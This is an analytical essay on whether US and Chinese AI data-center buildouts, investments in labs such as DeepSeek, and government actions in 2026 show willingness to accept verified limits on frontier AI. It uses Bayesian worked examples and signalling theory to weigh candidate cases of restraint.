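There is some evidence that the buildout aims at the frontier, but it is thinner. Xinhua lists large-model training among the network's uses. Huawei's documents indicate that Horinger has servers designed mainly for training and running large models. Bloomberg described the data center plan as fuel for an ambition to "surpass the US", although that wording is Bloomberg's own. China Mobile's general manager has promised domestic innovation "from chips to models".

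Building for wide adoption can also help frontier laboratories. Millions of users bring in revenue, and chips used to serve customers this year could help train a model next year. The emphasis on adoption shows what Chinese planners want first, but it doesn't show that they would refuse the most powerful systems if they had the chips. Investments in the laboratories are more direct evidence of their aims.

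### State money in DeepSeek

DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion in October 2026, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that the investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. In November, company registration records listed China Mobile and China Telecom among the investors, alongside private companies such as Tencent, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

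The state's part in DeepSeek's first funding round, which closed in June, is less certain. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, led the round, although *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) had reported in May that the Big Fund was the lead investor and that the check "came from the Chinese government". The Information reported that the round raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) and files that article under its coverage of the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which is weak evidence that the fund took part.

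These investments in DeepSeek matter because Liang repeatedly told investors in May that he was committed to pursuing AGI (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). Anyone who invested in October therefore had good reason to know that the money might fund frontier research. Two Chinese state-owned companies now own part of a frontier company, whereas the Genesis Mission is mostly a customer of such companies.

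The state's interest extends beyond DeepSeek. Lazarus cites PitchBook data showing fewer than 10 AI deals a year with government-linked investors before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025. Most of the companies that received this investment are probably nowhere near the frontier. But in April 2026, the NDRC reportedly told ByteDance and two frontier developers, Moonshot AI and StepFun, not to accept American investment without its approval. That suggests Beijing sees these laboratories as strategic assets, regardless of who owns them.

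The telecom operators may have had commercial motives, since they sell computing, DeepSeek needs a lot of it, and a stake could bring them business. A shareholder doesn't necessarily direct research, and Liang kept firm control of DeepSeek when he led the first round himself. Even so, a government determined to hold back from frontier AI whatever its rivals did would hardly have let its own companies buy into DeepSeek, so the investment is good evidence against unilateral restraint.

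The Chinese buildout is weaker evidence about conditional restraint. If Beijing accepted a verified cap on the largest training runs, the 10,000 businesses on the national computing platform could mostly carry on as before. China Mobile and China Telecom might lose much of what they had put into DeepSeek, but Beijing controls both operators and could order them to accept the loss. Washington would have to compel or compensate the private investors behind Stargate.

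## Whether a government willing to hold back would have built less

A buildout is evidence that a government is unwilling to hold back only to the extent that a willing government would have been less likely to build. Almost everyone agrees that an unwilling government would build. They disagree about how much a government that would accept a verified mutual limit would have built while waiting for one. Nobody can observe that amount, but the strength of the evidence depends on it.

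### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that an American official starts out 30% confident that China is restrained, and thinks there is a 99% chance that an unrestrained China would build. The official then sees China build.

If the restraint in question is conditional, a restrained China would probably build too, because it has no verified American limit to match. Put that probability at 90%. Bayes' rule then gives the official's new belief:

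(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.99) = 0.270 / 0.963 ≈ 28%

The official has learned almost nothing. If the restraint is unilateral, a restrained China would build much less often, say 20% of the time, perhaps when its companies evade the rules. The same calculation then gives 0.060 / 0.753, or about 8%.

Suppose instead that China visibly forgoes a frontier project. Under the conditional figures, a restrained China does this 10% of the time and an unrestrained one 1% of the time. The official's belief that China is restrained then rises to 0.030 / 0.037, or about 81%.

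| Kind of restraint | Chance that a restrained rival builds | Belief after seeing it build | Belief after seeing it forgo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 90% | 28% | 81% |
| Unilateral | 20% | 8% | 97% |
| In use | 99% | 30% | 30% |

The last row assumes that a government that would use its power with restraint is as likely to build as any other, so whether a government builds gives the official no evidence about its restraint.

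The conditional row is asymmetric because the official expects, before looking, to see China build 96.3% of the time and forgo building 3.7% of the time. The two possible new beliefs, weighted by those chances, must average to the original 30%. Seeing China build can therefore move the belief only slightly, while seeing it forgo building can move the belief a long way. One credible decision not to build may be stronger evidence about conditional restraint than many gigawatts of construction.

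A single policy explains all 50 data centers, so together they count as little more than one observation. If the official treated them as 50 separate observations and applied the conditional figures to each, the belief would wrongly fall below 1%. The official also cannot count the absence of a forgone project as further evidence, because in this example it is the same fact as the data centers.

The results are sensitive to two of the numbers. Someone who thinks a conditionally restrained China would build only half the time should end up at 18%, not 28%, after seeing it build. The 81% is more sensitive, because it depends on the assumption that an unrestrained China would almost never forgo anything. If it did so 5% of the time, as a trick or because it was short of chips, the belief would rise only to 46%, and at 10% it would not rise at all.

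Karl Mueller, a contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, gives a reason to expect the smaller movements. He argues that reputations change slowly because foreign audiences can nearly always find some action that fits what they already suspect. Holding back may therefore not make a country look much less threatening, even if racing may make it look more so.

### Why a restrained government might build anyway

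The 90% figure needs defending, and the best-known defense is the security dilemma. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argued that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain, for example, needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever the British intended.

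Jervis argues that the dilemma is driven most strongly by the fear of being exploited, which here means holding back while the rival doesn't. States that could survive a rival's cheating can wait, while vulnerable ones may have to act at the first ambiguous sign of danger. He cites the American debate over whether to rush the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash program thought the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain.

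A government that believes AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage is in the same position as the hydrogen bomb's supporters were, and might build very fast even if it would prefer that nobody did. The officials who take the technology most seriously could therefore build the most and also have the most to gain from a mutual limit.

Sometimes officials never consider a mutual limit. Jervis describes a British army memo from 1903 that compared three outcomes for railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan: Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build. If both built, Britain would spend a good deal of money and be no better off, but that was still preferable to letting Russia build alone, so the memo favored building. Jervis points out that the memo never mentioned a fourth outcome, in which neither side built. An official in Washington or Beijing who compares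 the same three outcomes for data centers will reach the same conclusion, even if their government would have accepted a fair deal.

Distrust can also lead a government to build even if it would hold back when others did, as in the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, and companies would have built many data centers for the revenue alone. Each additional reason makes building more likely. Suppose such a government had a 60% chance of building because it feared falling behind and, independently, a 75% chance of building or allowing data centers for the sake of growth. The chance that at least one reason would be enough is 1 − (0.40 × 0.25), or 90%.

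Under Jervis's argument about vulnerability, the United States has somewhat less of an excuse for building than China. Its companies have far more computing and a better supply of chips, so an American government willing to hold back could wait with less risk. If that lowers such a government's chance of building to 70%, a Chinese official who initially put the chance that the American government was willing to hold back at 30% should lower it to 23% after seeing America build. That drop is larger than two percentage points, but still far from conclusive.

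The security dilemma can also make observers too generous. Partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War, British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a ruler with limited and legitimate grievances. Jervis thinks their policy would have suited a Germany that was content with the status quo, but it helped to destroy Europe. The dilemma explains why a restrained government might build, but it gives no reason to think that a particular government is restrained. In the example, seeing a data center never raises the official's belief above 30%.

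### Telling military AI from civilian AI

Jervis thought the security dilemma would nearly disappear if states could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, since a peaceful state could then arm itself without alarming anyone. With AI, an outsider first has to work out whether a project is military at all. Kot's Oxford master's thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (2025), studies how easily one state can tell another's military uses of a technology from its civilian ones, which Kot calls dual-use distinguishability.

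Earlier research focused mainly on the technology itself. Kot also considers two features of the country that owns it: how far the state controls private business, and how closely civilian and military industry work together. These features help explain why Washington worries less about Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips than about China's progress.

Kot examined a single case, American export controls on China since the People's Republic was founded in 1949. Kot used process tracing, which follows a chain of decisions to see whether the proposed cause was at work, and measured how threatened Washington felt by how strict the controls were. Kot also gathered the entries on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organizations that face restrictions on receiving American technology, and used a language model to sort the official reasons for each listing.

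The controls broadly followed the pattern Kot expected. Under Mao, when the state ran the economy largely for military ends, Washington kept a total embargo for about two decades. In the 1990s, as Chinese firms gained independence, it allowed most civilian sales and restricted military ones. Xi then promoted "military-civil fusion", a strategy of drawing civilian technology into the armed forces, and the controls tightened. From May 2019 to March 2025, the number of Chinese organizations on the list for military uses rose from 132 to 712. In October 2022, Washington stopped distinguishing among Chinese buyers of advanced computing chips and restricted sales to the whole country.

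American officials had some reason to doubt that they could tell military buyers from civilian ones. Kot cites a CSET study of 343 AI contracts that the Chinese military published in 2020, which found that 61% of the known suppliers were private technology companies. Most were small, and two thirds were founded in 2010 or later. Officials are also likely to make mistakes when they label companies as military. The Pentagon put the phone maker Xiaomi on a blacklist of military companies, then removed it after a legal challenge.

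Kot's thesis is better evidence about American fears than about Chinese intentions. Kot concedes that hostility towards China could have caused both the controls and the belief that Chinese civilian technology was really military, and a single case can't separate the two explanations. The 1980s fit the theory poorly. Washington loosened controls to strengthen China against the Soviet Union and even sold it some weapons, so it hardly mattered whether a buyer was civilian. Kot also leaves out how China sees the United States, although Chinese strategists have long studied how closely American companies work with the armed forces.

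A peaceful government and an aggressive one would put up similar buildings and buy similar chips, so a buildout is weak evidence of which kind of government is behind it. Washington responded to this uncertainty by assuming the worst. That may be a sensible precaution, but citing it as proof of what Beijing intends is circular reasoning.

### Secrecy and military ownership

Some details of a buildout could reveal more about a government's intentions than its size does. Jervis observes that states pay special attention to actions that a peaceful power would have no reason to take. A new railway, for example, alarms neighbors more if it has no commercial value. In January 1939, when Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain that Hitler was arming for defense, Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack and asked why it needed more weapons. Jervis warns that such inferences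 often go wrong, because states underestimate how threatening they look to others. The inferences are most reliable for actions that a restrained government would rarely have reason to take.

Even a peaceful government might hide where its most important computers are. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) argues that data centers serving armed forces could plausibly become targets, much as airfields and missile silos did in the Cold War. An enemy could also attack them through computer networks or supply chains, or stir up local opposition to them. Secrecy about locations therefore doesn't necessarily show that a government is unwilling to hold back, although a verified limit would eventually require it to declare its sites. The government would have less excuse for hiding the number of computers from a rival that was negotiating a cap.

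Much of the American buildout is publicly known. The Chinese government publishes national totals but omits details that outsiders need to interpret them, though poor statistics probably explain some of the omissions.

A deliberately hidden cluster would be much stronger evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests searching for one with satellite and infrared images, records from suppliers of specialized data center parts, and inspections of suspect sites. The search gets harder as developers learn to spread training over many smaller clusters. Public databases of AI sites are far from complete, so the lack of a known hidden cluster is weak reassurance about either country.

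*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI data centers off military installations, because inspectors there might see sensitive things unrelated to AI. A government preparing for inspections would have reason to follow that advice, but the US Army is putting AI data centers on its installations.

In November 2026, the US Army invited developers to lease land at nine bases, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood, for power plants and commercial data centers, according to *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026). Two projects are further along. The Army has chosen the investment firm Carlyle to build at Fort Bliss in Texas and the developer CyrusOne to build at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, according to *以土地换算力* ("Trading land for computing power", 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn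 that cites the *Financial Times*. Each project would cost about $2 billion. The developers would pay for everything, and the Army would get computing power in return for the land. The Army eventually wants campuses that combine commercial work with sensitive military data.

This is mild evidence against conditional restraint, because mixing the two kinds of work would make a later inspection harder. But the Army has another obvious motive: to get computing without paying to build it. The sites are also probably too small for a frontier training run. If the $2 billion includes the chips, it would pay for about 53 megawatts of computing equipment at the prices Epoch AI uses, or one sixteenth of what Abilene has.

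The best-known Chinese sites have civilian owners. Huawei owns the chips at Horinger, and the telecom operators answer to the state but are not part of the army. Civilian ownership offers limited reassurance about military use, because the Chinese military buys so much of its AI from private suppliers that it doesn't have to own a data center. The same is true of the Pentagon, which has contracts with four frontier companies.

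### Training, and speed beyond demand

What the computers are used for matters more than who owns them, because a cap would fall on the largest training runs. Training capacity is therefore closer to what a government would have to give up than capacity for serving users is. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would stand out from ordinary AI because it would need the largest data centers and recognizable AI chips. They add that it could become harder to spot if developers learned to train across scattered sites or needed much less computing.

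By this test, the American buildout looks more like an effort to train frontier models than China's does. Abilene's chips are all on one campus, which suits a very large training run, although OpenAI also needs computing to serve ChatGPT's users. China's scattered national network is better suited to serving users, and Horinger is smaller than the largest American sites.

Even a site that only trained frontier models would be evidence mainly against unilateral restraint, because a government that would stop only if its rival stopped would presumably keep training in the meantime. How the government arranged the work could reveal more about whether it would accept a limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends putting AI in buildings without other power-hungry computing, so that inspectors could learn something from a building's electricity use, and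 rates this as highly feasible within one to two years. A government that wanted a cap could ask companies to start doing this before it had a treaty.

The American rush to build has a commercial explanation so far. Private investors carry most of the visible risk, and companies that pay extra for their own power to open sooner presumably expect early capacity to earn money. They may be wrong about future demand, but that would not make the buildout a military program. Building faster than customers could ever pay for would be comparable to building a railway with no commercial value. If customers failed to appear and Washington paid to keep the sites growing anyway, the commercial explanation would be much weaker.

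China's empty data centers are poor evidence that it is racing to build powerful AI, because many are older sites unsuited to AI. The state may also build ahead of demand simply to support the economy. Its target for 2030 implies a slowdown, which would be surprising from a government determined to build regardless of cost, unless officials expect a shortage of chips.

### Refusing inspection

A government's refusal to accept inspections would be the most direct evidence on whether it would practice conditional restraint, since that term includes verification. But some governments have refused inspections for reasons other than unwillingness to hold back. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control during the Cold War. The two superpowers reached agreements in the early 1970s by relying on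 satellites and other remote monitoring. In the 1990s, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets, which AI companies also have.

Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is so rare mainly because it is hard to confirm compliance without exposing military secrets. A restrained government could reasonably reject inspectors who wanted to read a model's code, but it would have less reason to reject a count of the chips at its few largest sites.

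Suppose, again for illustration, that a conditionally restrained government would refuse a narrow request of this kind 30% of the time, and an unrestrained one 80% of the time. An observer who initially thought there was a 30% chance that the government was conditionally restrained would lower that estimate to 14% after a refusal and raise it to 60% after an acceptance. Either answer would be far more informative than seeing the government build another data center.

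Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly faced a request for inspections, so their records give only hints of how they would respond. Trump dropped the rule that would have made companies report their largest clusters, while China's industry ministry says it can now monitor computing capacity across the country. Beijing might therefore be quicker to produce a list of sites for inspectors to check. But it probably wanted the monitoring system to manage its own network, and it has not offered to share the results with anyone else.

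Jervis suggests a way to test whether rivals are willing to hold back. They can break a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each can see whether the other has cooperated before going further, and neither loses much if the other cheats. The United States and China could begin by letting each other's inspectors count the chips at one large site in each country, perhaps Abilene and Horinger, without either having to stop building first.

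## Whether either government has given up a frontier project

No known public source shows the American or Chinese government giving up a frontier project for the sake of restraint. Companies have dropped sites and delayed models, towns have voted down data centers, and in June 2026 Washington forced a company to take two of its best models offline. None of these cases qualifies, given who made the decision and why.

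The evidence for this is mostly American news coverage from June to December 2026, statements by the two governments and by AI companies, bills in Congress, and studies of the data centers. It doesn't include a systematic search of Chinese ministry documents or procurement notices, where a canceled project might appear, so the finding is firmer for the American government than for the Chinese government.

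The candidates are easier to judge when sorted by why the project didn't happen. A project is blocked if a country's government and companies can't get what they need for it, such as chips. It is unaffordable if nobody will pay for it, and postponed if somebody still intends to do it. Often the decision belongs to someone other than the national government, such as a company or a town. A project counts as forgone only if the national government deliberately gave it up or refused to allow it, and even then the motive might not be restraint.

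### Data centers that moved or lost a vote

OpenAI dropped a plan to expand its Abilene site from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI, it decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft made a deal with the same developer for a 900-megawatt site next door, which matches the amount OpenAI dropped. If OpenAI also builds its share elsewhere, the United States could end up with more computing capacity than under the original plan. This was a company's commercial decision, and nobody gave up any capacity.

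American voters sided against data centers in local ballot measures in November 2026, and Lordstown and New York State have their own restrictions. The national government made none of these refusals, and a developer turned away in one county can seek approval in another. National policy favored building more. On September 29, Trump backed more data centers at an event with AI executives, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

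Local opposition may be better evidence of what a later American government could do. A poll for the newsletter Transformer found that voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown, which would make a limit easier to justify to Americans.

Congress came a little closer to giving up a frontier project when it rejected the administration's $1.2 billion request for AI supercomputers and the office responsible for them. But this was a budget decision, and the White House wanted the machines, so the case is best labeled "unaffordable."

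China's curbs on surplus data centers give up no frontier project, though they seem a more promising example of restraint because the national government is limiting its own country's buildout. Surplus sites don't have enough customers, often because they are unsuited to AI, so stopping more of them saves money. The curbs might even help the frontier laboratories if the chips and power go to better sites instead.

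### Chips that China could not buy, or would not

China's laboratories would almost certainly train larger models if they had more chips, but American export controls block those training runs. There is plainly demand for the chips. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China through the company Megaspeed, and that he said he hadn't known about it.

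The export controls aren't an example of American restraint either. Nvidia loses sales, but the United States gives up none of its own projects, and the controls are meant to slow its rival.

Beijing's discouragement of Nvidia purchases is the most interesting Chinese candidate. The national government could have decided otherwise, and it gave up AI capability that its companies wanted. This might count as restraint if the definition left out motives.

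Beijing's likely motive is self-reliance. A Chinese company that can't easily buy from Nvidia has more reason to buy from Huawei, and Huawei needs customers to improve. A government that wanted to win a long race could well accept weaker laboratories this year for a stronger chip industry later. Chinese companies can also rent computing abroad, which recovers some of what they lose. The policy isn't known to have prevented any training run, so Beijing gave up chips but no identifiable project.

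### Models that companies held back

The clearest case of anybody slowing down on purpose comes from a company. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. On November 30 he disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data.)

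Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains any model that "advances the frontier" before using that model to speed up research on the next one.

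A six-week delay could matter commercially, since Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic still plans to train the model, so it has postponed the project rather than given it up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. He also wants the US government to keep its export controls. An official in Beijing could therefore believe everything said about the delay and still conclude that Anthropic intends to stay ahead of China.

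ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Altman also scaled back OpenAI's development in September, writing, "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." This was again a company's decision rather than the government's. Trump was playing down the need to slow anything, and had told reporters earlier that month that "whoever wins with AI wins."

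Companies have also released models to selected users only. Anthropic first offered its Mythos model to a handful of partners through a cybersecurity program, Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar program, Daybreak. In a limited release, the company has already trained the model, and both it and the selected users have access to the model's capabilities.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

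The nearest thing to a counterexample came on June 12, 2026, when Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, about two models it had released only days before. Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that Anthropic had to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the company's statement that it could comply only by disabling both models for all its customers. The letter cited national security but gave no details.

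This national government decision about frontier models had an immediate effect. It also surprised people, because the administration had just chosen a gentler approach. An executive order from early June asked companies to let the government assess frontier models for up to 30 days before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The scheme was voluntary and gave officials no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The Commerce Department then used export controls instead. A briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026), called the department's letter an escalation in the use of those controls.

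The order still isn't a case of a government giving up a frontier project. The models already existed, so nobody gave up building or training anything. The suspension was also short. Anthropic restored access on July 1, after adding safeguards that block some cybersecurity requests.

The third reason, and the one that matters most to a rival, is that the order restricted access by nationality. It required Anthropic to keep the models from foreigners, and Americans lost access only because the company couldn't separate the two groups. A government seeking an advantage over China would also block Chinese users from its best models, so the order is not evidence that Washington would hold back for China's sake.

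The order does show that Washington has more power over AI companies than it seemed to have. Export controls took effect on a finished model within hours, and because the order covered foreign employees, a similar one might seriously disrupt a training run. A court might disagree, but it is now harder to argue that lack of means explains why the American government has never stopped a frontier project.

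Washington has kept using this influence. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was deciding which organizations could use the newest models and had asked OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 release. A White House official replied that the government doesn't approve private releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). By October, Conner (2026) was describing the arrangement as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

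All of this concerns who may use a model and when. The White House has been much more relaxed about what companies build. On September 29, six AI companies signed an accord with Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A White House body, the SI Force, has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. The deadline doesn't itself restrict what developers build, though an auditor might find a reason to delay a model.

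| Candidate | Who decided | What happened | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Abilene expansion | OpenAI | Capacity moved elsewhere, and Microsoft took a site next door | Decided by someone else |
| American local votes and bans | Voters, towns, New York State | Some sites lost permission or must wait | Decided by someone else |
| Federal AI supercomputers | Congress | Both chambers rejected the $1.2 billion request | Unaffordable |
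| Surplus Chinese data centers | Beijing | Curbs on sites without enough customers | Unaffordable, and not frontier projects |
| Larger Chinese training runs | Washington | Export controls keep chips scarce | Blocked |
| Nvidia chips that Beijing discouraged | Beijing | Companies turn to Huawei or rent abroad | None fits: Beijing gave up chips for self-reliance, but no known project |
| Anthropic's next model | Anthropic | Pretraining starts at least six weeks late | Postponed |
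| Models for selected users | Companies, and since July 2026 partly Washington | A few organizations use models that others can't | Decided by someone else, at least at first |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | Offline for almost three weeks | Postponed |

### What secrecy could be hiding

A government might have given up a project without telling anyone. Announcing the decision would reveal what it had been able to build, and could make its leaders look weak at home. The White House finalized a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but hasn't published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and Conner points out that outsiders don't know which models it covers. Officials could already have persuaded a company to shelve a project under this framework without the public knowing. Anthropic's delay became public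 only because Amodei chose to write about it.

Secrecy could also make a government look more restrained in the public record than it is, because it could be running a frontier project that nobody outside knows about. If it gave up a visible project, the work could continue in the hidden one.

If a government held back in secret, that would still be a historical example of restraint, but it would do little for trust, because a rival can't be reassured by something it doesn't know about. Through their intelligence agencies, though, Washington and Beijing may each know of decisions by the other that the public doesn't. Their views of each other could therefore be better founded than views based on the public record, or simply different.

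The possibility of secret decisions makes the missing forgone project slightly weaker evidence than it looks. Take the earlier example of an American official who thinks there is a 30% chance that China is conditionally restrained, and that a restrained China would forgo a frontier project 10% of the time and an unrestrained one 1% of the time. Suppose the official would hear about only half of such decisions. The chance of hearing nothing is then 1 − (0.10 × 0.5), or 95%, if China is restrained, and 1 − (0.01 × 0.5), or 99.5%, if it isn't. After hearing nothing, the official's belief should be:

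(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.995) = 0.285 / 0.9815 ≈ 29%

If the official would hear about every decision, the answer would be 28%, so the silence is very weak evidence for or against conditional restraint. Secrecy gives even less support to the view that the two governments are unilaterally restrained, because satellites can observe the gigawatts of computing capacity a government has allowed, even if it hides a canceled project.

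### What the two governments have agreed while building

After the September 2026 summit, the two governments described their new AI dialogue and incident channel in almost identical sentences, but named the technology differently. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the White House announcing a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council announcing a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement did not say this.

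Many people use "superintelligence" for the small class of future systems that worry them most, while Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI. This difference could matter if the talks ever become serious, because an agreement to limit "super intelligence" could cover almost no AI systems or almost all of them, depending on the reader's definition.

The two governments can be specific when they want to. At the same summit, according to the White House, China agreed to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028, and the two sides kept working on tariff cuts for roughly $30 billion of goods. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists these alongside the AI items, which include no quantities and don't mention chips, training runs or sites.

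The report also describes a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. Like the incident channel, it could stop a misunderstanding from getting worse, which is useful while both countries are building quickly. But these arrangements are for emergencies. Berkowitz noted that the governments hadn't said what notice each would have to give the other. The channel would at least help each side keep track of the other's frontier projects if it required notice before very large training runs, but it would help much less if it only required reports after accidents.

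The next exchange was due in November. On November 11, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the new dialogue had begun and that the two countries were setting up the channel. So the channel was apparently still unfinished about six weeks after the summit. There is no known published result from a November session of the dialogue.

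The statement from Shenzhen in November was that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Of the three senses of restraint, this is closest to restraint in use, but it is much narrower. A human could be involved in every decision and still decide to use AI against a rival's nuclear forces. Udinmwen also notes that the agreement came even as Washington was strengthening a ban on Chinese companies.

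None of these agreements limits a project in either country. Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but both have also stressed AI's importance in global competition, which makes strong joint action very difficult. The governments have agreed on the things that require the smallest concessions, as you would expect either at the start of a negotiation or from two governments that don't intend to go further.

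### Bills that would let Washington stop a model

A president who promised Beijing a verified limit would need a reliable way to make American companies obey it. An export-control letter might work for a while, but a law would be much stronger. Hashim and colleagues compare three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by December 4, 2026, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up testing for advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones.

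The FRONTIER Act is the mildest. The original July version, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte, emphasized audits, incident reports and uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A revision by Democrat Lori Trahan leaves stronger state laws in place and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision.

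Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before it released an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. That would still be a real change, because companies and foreign governments could then read the rules.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, bears most directly on frontier projects. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. It would also let the government's AI testing center, CAISI, limit how fast capabilities grow or limit "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is the most obvious input, so CAISI could presumably cap the size of a training run. The other two bills deal mainly with finished models, which is too late if the danger comes from training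 them.

The draft's main weakness is its timing. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect 18 months after signing, or in July 2028 if Trump signed the bill on January 1, 2027.

He may never get the chance. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats will control Congress from January, which should help, but a president who wants to press ahead can veto their bills.

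The bills address dangers to Americans, and their main provisions don't depend on what China does. If the commerce secretary used the SAFE AI Act to stop a training run while Chinese laboratories carried on, that would count as giving up a project, and it would possibly be the first known case of unilateral restraint by either government. The same power would make it easier for Washington to promise conditional restraint, because it could tell Beijing which law it would use to keep its side of a deal.

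It is unclear whether any Chinese law explicitly lets officials stop a training run, but Beijing may have less need of such a law. In April, the planning agency reportedly made AI companies seek approval for American investment. Officials with that power can probably also tell a company not to train a model, though there is no known case of them doing so.

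## What a forgone project would need to look like to count as a signal

Spending heavily on something peaceful, such as a large institute for testing AI, would not convince a rival that a government is restrained. An aggressive government would spend the money too, as Patell and Guest argue. Both kinds of government want to avoid a preventive attack while building powerful AI, but the aggressive one gains more from avoiding it, since it gets peace and also keeps its chance to dominate others. It will therefore spend as much as a restrained government would.

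A government offering false reassurance values being believed more than an honest one does. With threats, it is usually the other way round. When a government mobilizes troops over a disputed territory, a bluffer tends to drop out first because it values the territory less than a government ready to fight for it does. Spreading the payments over many years doesn't solve this problem with reassurance if the government owes them regardless of what it does later.

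Patell and Guest are writing about restraint in use, but their reasoning also applies to forgone projects. For a forgone project to count as a signal, an aggressive government must lose more by giving it up than a restrained one would, and the difference must outweigh the aggressive government's extra reason to pretend to be restrained.

### When only a restrained government would pay

Let V be the value to a government of being trusted and C the cost to it of forgoing the project, with R for a restrained government and A for an aggressive one. The sacrifice separates the two when:

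V(R) > C(R) and V(A) < C(A)

The restrained government then finds the sacrifice worth making, while the aggressive one would rather keep the project and put up with distrust.

Suppose being trusted is worth 10 to a restrained government and 15 to an aggressive one, and wasting money costs them both the same. Both would waste 5 to be trusted, and neither would waste 20. Only the aggressive government would waste 12, so an observer who took that spending as a sign of restraint would trust the wrong government. There is no amount that only the restrained government would waste.

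A frontier training site can be a better signal because the two governments want it for different reasons. It might be worth 6 to the restrained government, which wants growth and some insurance against a rival that cheats, and 25 to the aggressive one, which also needs it to get ahead and stay there. The restrained government would give up the site because it would gain 10 by doing so, more than the site is worth to it. The aggressive government would gain only 15, so it would keep the site.

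A government that cancels such a site while its rival keeps building has shown some unilateral restraint. Its rival probably cares more about conditional restraint. The cancellation is evidence of that too, because a government willing to stop alone would presumably stop if its rival did.

The condition can fail for either type of government. A restrained but frightened government might value the site at 12, mostly as insurance, and then neither type would cancel it. An aggressive government that expected an attack might value trust at 30, and then it would cancel the site as well. The rival would then learn nothing about the government's intentions, though it would face one fewer site.

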